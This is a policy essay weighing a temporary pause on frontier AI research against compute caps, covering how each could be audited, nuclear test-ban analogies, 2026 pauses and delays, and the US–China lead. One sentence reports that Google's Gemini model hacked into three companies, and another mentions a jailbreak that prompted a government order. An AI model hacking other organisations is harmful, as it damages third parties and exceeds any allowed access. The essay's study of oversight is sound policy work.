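The simplest option on the AI Futures Project's list is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models the developer has not released. A regulator could enforce it by raising the external-inference floor to 100%, so that every chip either serves customers or sits unused. The developer with 1,000,000 chips would have to stop using 600,000 of them for experiments, training and research agents, but customers could keep using its existing models. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until a regulator is ready to run the compute floors or the nine-month rule. The group might skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

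The other rule, a ban on internal use, would forbid staff to run any model for any purpose. It would stop everyday uses of AI that a 100% floor would still allow, such as the finance team buying access to a rival's model like any other customer. It would also switch off AI that the developer's own systems rely on, such as the automated reviewer that checks code changes at Anthropic.

However, a ban on internal use would still let people train new models. Taken literally, it would stop reinforcement learning and most testing, because both involve running a model. If the regulator exempted those, human researchers could keep using all 600,000 chips. By the earlier estimates, the ban would then slow their research by a factor of about two, while limiting capability research to 100,000 chips would slow it by a factor of about four. The ban would have a larger effect as AI did more of the research,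 but today a tight compute cap would slow progress more, and a pause would slow it further.

### What a pause costs compared with a cap

A pause takes the least time to set up. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. The regulator would not need publication rules for safety research, a way to measure capability, or a list of models old enough to help with research. The compute floors work well only with the first two.

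A full stop harms safety research more than a partial limit does. Under a 100% floor, safety researchers would lose their compute along with everyone else. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, a full stop that ends experiments on those models would waste much of the time it gains.

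The AI Futures Project would like some safety research to continue during a pause, but notes that the regulator would then have to separate it from capability research again. If the developer could use 250,000 chips for published safety research and the rest only for customers, the rule would be the same as the group's compute floors without the 50,000 chips left for capability research, and would need nearly all the same auditing. A pause is therefore simple only if it is short enough for safety researchers to do without their experiments.

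The developer could keep selling its existing models, which would limit the fall in revenue. The main cost would be idle chips. If customers wanted no more than the 400,000 chips they use now, the other 600,000 would be idle. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $10.5 billion a year. Under the compute floors, about 429,000 chips would be idle, costing $7.5 billion a year. The developer could probably sell some of this capacity, since demand has exceeded supply.

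A pause is also harder to sustain than a cap, because the gain from breaking it keeps growing. A cap lets a developer release some of the overhang along the way.

### Is zero easier to verify than a number?

An auditor who finds one research job during a pause has proved a breach. Under a cap of 50,000 chips, the same job might be legal, and the auditor would have to show that the developer's research used more than 50,000 chips in total.

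More people could also report a breach of a pause than a breach of a cap. An engineer who sees a training run during a pause knows that the company is breaking the rule. Under a cap, the same engineer would need to know how much computing power the company has used in total, which perhaps only a few managers know.

Some technical checks also become more useful during a pause. Power meters and network taps can help tell training from inference, and a pause forbids all training. They do much less to expose research agents. felipecalerof argues that a cap on research compute is harder to police than a limit on a single large training run, because developers spread research compute over many experiments and data jobs. A pause has the same weakness, since small experiments are just as hard to spot when all of them are illegal.

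Hidden research is about as hard to find under a pause as under a cap. Suppose the developer labels 20,000 research chips as serving customers. To have a 95% chance of including at least one chip-hour of hidden research, an auditor would have to sample about 150 chip-hours under a pause and about 140 under a cap of 50,000 chips. In either case, one clearly false label proves that the developer lied. An unlisted data centre would be equally hard to find under either policy.

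A regulator would still need to track total computing use under a full stop. If an audit leaves 2% of chip time unexplained, equivalent to 20,000 chips, a regulator enforcing a cap can count those chips against the developer's allowance. A full stop has no allowance, so the regulator would have to treat every badly logged job as a breach or tolerate a small unexplained amount, perhaps 5,000 chips. A developer that learned the tolerance could use that amount for research, and the full stop would then become a very small cap.

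A limit of zero therefore makes a breach easier to recognise and prove, but not much easier to detect.

### What nuclear treaties suggest

Governments have tried both a partial limit and a full ban on nuclear tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* It left out underground tests, which countries could not reliably detect from a distance. Governments signed the treaty in August 1963, and it came into force two months later.

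In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons instead of banning them. To check compliance, each country had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, whose strength depends partly on the rock around the test site. In the 1980s, the US government accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, which the Soviet government denied. The treaty came into force only in December 1990, after the two countries agreed on a new verification protocol that allowed measurements at the test sites.

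The delay also had causes other than verification, such as President Carter's attempt to negotiate a ban on all tests instead. From 1976, both countries said they would respect the limit, so it may have restrained them even before it was ratified. And a full ban has not guaranteed success, since a 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never come into force. These cases suggest that a rule's chances depend at least as much on how easily other countries can detect a breach as on whether the rule is a full ban. A few thousand research agents would be harder to detect than a large training run, much as a small underground test is harder to detect than one in the atmosphere.

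Amodei has compared a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to SALT, the US-Soviet talks that capped missiles in the 1970s. The New Indian Express objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement the way satellites can count missiles. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions.

The objection is strong against limiting the pace of research directly, but weaker against a compute cap, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, though many of them fit in an ordinary building. But when the first SALT agreement froze the number of missile launchers, which were the easiest things to count, both countries went on to fit more warheads to each missile. A developer under a chip cap would likewise try to get more research out of each chip.

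### The pauses and delays of 2026

AI companies and the US government stopped or delayed several AI projects in 2026. OpenAI paused training in August, after the Hugging Face incident, and again in September. It could act quickly because its own managers gave the orders and did not have to agree with anyone on how to define or measure research. But outsiders had little evidence beyond OpenAI's own statements that training had stopped, since it did not sign its agreements with outside assessors until November.

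OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anyone can confirm that a company has not released a model. But halting a rollout does not prevent the developer's own researchers from using the model, and internal limits are meant to control that use.

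Outsiders may not learn what happens inside an AI developer for months. KTVU reports that Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May, and only after the Wall Street Journal inquired. A breach of a pause could stay hidden for at least as long, because the developer would be trying to conceal it.

Anthropic's delay is narrower. It covers one large training run, so smaller research can continue. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would put off pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports him saying that no particular incident caused the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. METR's six embedded staff may be able to see whether the run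 has started, because pretraining a frontier model occupies many chips for a long time, but Anthropic alone decides when it has made enough progress.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, WPXI reports, so the delay did not obviously alarm investors. But the rise is weak evidence about what a delay costs, because the shares had been trading for only eleven days and Amodei's essay covered much else.

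The US government's intervention in June was faster and much less open. According to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday and took it offline by Friday, after the Commerce Department sent a private letter restricting foreign access to the model. The government apparently acted because of concern about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

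Customers could see that the model was no longer available, but the letter was not public. Restricting foreign access would not by itself stop American staff from using the model inside the company, and nothing in Schneider's account suggests that internal use stopped. The order therefore ended customers' access without clearly limiting the research that a pause or cap would target.

A power to stop individual models could also be abused, because officials can direct such an order at one company and keep its terms secret. The AI Futures Project argues that compute limits are less open to abuse, since they would apply equally to every frontier company. The government could still ignore a favoured company's violations, but the group thinks people would be more likely to notice that than a biased judgement about risk.

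### When a full stop is the better choice

felipecalerof generally prefers a cap, because nobody knows exactly when the critical window for preparation will open. A pause that comes too early prevents researchers from learning where it is. Even a well-timed pause becomes less useful once researchers have learned most of what they can from the models they have. They would then need slightly more capable ones to make further progress on safety.

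felipecalerof gives several conditions under which a pause could still be the right choice:

- Harm might increase very suddenly, so that a small gain in capability turned a manageable model into a catastrophic one.
- Preparation might be almost as effective now as it would be closer to the danger, so there would be little reason to let AI advance first.
- There might be no reliable warning signs of dangerous capabilities.
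- Preparation might take so long that even slow progress would not leave enough time.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, believe that something close to the last two conditions already holds. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, so governments should stop well short of that point instead of approaching it slowly. They also think that aligning superintelligence is probably very difficult and that a halt might have to last for decades.

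Their proposed treaty, led by the United States and China, would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. This is a strict limit, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the maximum. The treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site. In 2025, that many chips cost about $500,000.

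A limit on training would weaken as methods improved, so the treaty would also ban research aimed at more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues warn that a single invention can speed up this weakening. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about sevenfold. The researchers think inspectors could check compliance with the research ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

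However, the treaty would let people keep running existing models, and Scher and colleagues say that controlling inference would require more invasive measures. They warn that governments would need these controls if a halt began after AI could automate much of AI research. AI may be near or past that point, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's merged code. A treaty signed now might therefore need to limit internal use as well as training.

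Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would delay benefits, give up the US lead and create powers that governments could abuse. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. Their case for a halt rests mainly on the claims that alignment is hard and that tests will not give enough warning. Someone who expects danger to grow gradually and visibly has much less reason to prefer a halt to a cap.

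Amodei rejects a halt partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi replies that this is an objection to a pause by one country, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. thezvi also thinks the US lead is large enough to make the problem manageable. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded it could not build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would know.

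### How long the US lead would last

Estimates of the US lead over China depend on how much Chinese developers gain from following American ones. In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese AI was about six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not follow US work.

The higher figure draws on an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which found that the leading US developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. On past trends, that should produce a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's output. ChinaTalk thinks they gain a little more by waiting for training data to become cheaper, picking up published ideas and stealing secrets. They seem to have gained most in coding by AI agents,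 the skill that matters most for automating research.

If US developers stopped improving their models, Chinese developers could keep learning from the models already on sale until they caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate that this would take around six months. The AI Futures Project puts the current US lead at four to eight months but estimates that catching up would take about a year, because China would have less and less American progress to copy.

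A cap would shrink the US lead over China more slowly than a halt would, but how much more slowly depends on which estimate is right. Suppose the lead is six months. If China would need six months to catch up during a halt, it is advancing as fast as US developers are now. If it would need twelve, it is advancing half as fast. The table shows how many months China would take to catch up if its pace stayed constant.

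| US pace under the limit | China at the full US pace | China at half the US pace |
|---|---|---|
| Halted | 6 | 12 |
| One-sixth of today's | 7 | 18 |
| One-quarter of today's | 8 | 24 |
| Half of today's | 12 | Never |

In the left column, China would catch up only two months later under a cap that slowed US research fourfold than under a halt. In the right column, it would catch up a year later. ChinaTalk's view is closer to the right column, because it expects the United States to lose part of its lead under limits on compute or automated research, but probably not all of it.

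Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's six-week delay is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, although Anthropic loses less than six weeks of progress because its other research continues.

The United States can also preserve its lead by slowing Chinese developers down. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all overseas compute. Z.AI's next flagship model is already late, partly because US companies have become better at blocking distillation,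 and the rule could delay it until 2027.

These predictions come from anonymous sources, and the effect will vary between companies. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese-made chips can sustain long training runs.

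A bigger lead may not persuade the United States to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. She argues that fear of losing to China persists even though evaluations consistently show Chinese models behind. A law could reduce this problem by stating in advance how small the lead must become before the limit loosens.

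Chip restrictions also don't make China want to slow down. The New Indian Express describes a two-player race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one scenario, the leader pauses while the follower sprints. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips.

### Why an agreement between states may start with most chips off

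The AI Futures Project thinks a pause by the United States alone could gain about a year at most, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. But an agreement reached in a hurry would be harder to verify. The countries involved would not readily trust each other's records or auditors, so the group thinks each might have to temporarily shut down the large majority of its AI chips.

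A data centre that is switched off is easier to check than one with permitted uses, because it draws little power and gives off little heat. A full stop of this kind is simpler to verify than a partial limit, but only because it also ends permitted work. If a country switched off 80% of its chips, the developer in the example would have 200,000 left, half of what its customers use today.

If engineers had already converted data centres to inference only, both countries could leave more chips running and avoid much of this cost. The AI Futures Project recommends developing these conversions in advance, though the two governments would still need other checks on research agents.

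### Which to choose, and when to use both

| Situation | Better choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model has just behaved dangerously, and no audit system is ready | A pause on improving models, lasting weeks or a few months | The regulator can order it quickly, and any research job is a breach |
| Danger is growing gradually, and auditors can see job records and customer bills | A cap on all research compute | Safety research can continue, and the regulator can adjust the limit |
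| A rival is less than a year behind and will not slow down | A moderate cap, with a short pause in reserve | A cap uses up the lead more slowly |
| Nobody can tell how close catastrophic capabilities are, and all leading countries will take part | A long halt on training and capability research | Slow progress might pass the danger point without warning |
| Rival states agree to stop but do not trust each other's records | Most chips switched off at first, then inference-only data centres | Inspectors can see that a site is off without reading its records |

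A regulator could also use a pause and a cap in sequence. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with the pause, then moving to either the compute floors or the nine-month rule. felipecalerof describes a different order, in which a cap slows AI's approach to the critical window, a pause holds it there for a while, and then a cap lets it advance slowly.

Whether to start with a cap or a pause depends on how much warning there is. If a crisis has already begun, the pause has to come first, because an audit system takes time to build. If there is still time, starting with a moderate cap would give auditors practice with the developer's records before a pause depended on those records.

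In either case, when the pause ends, the law should replace it with a cap that the regulator raises in steps, so that research does not return to full speed at once.
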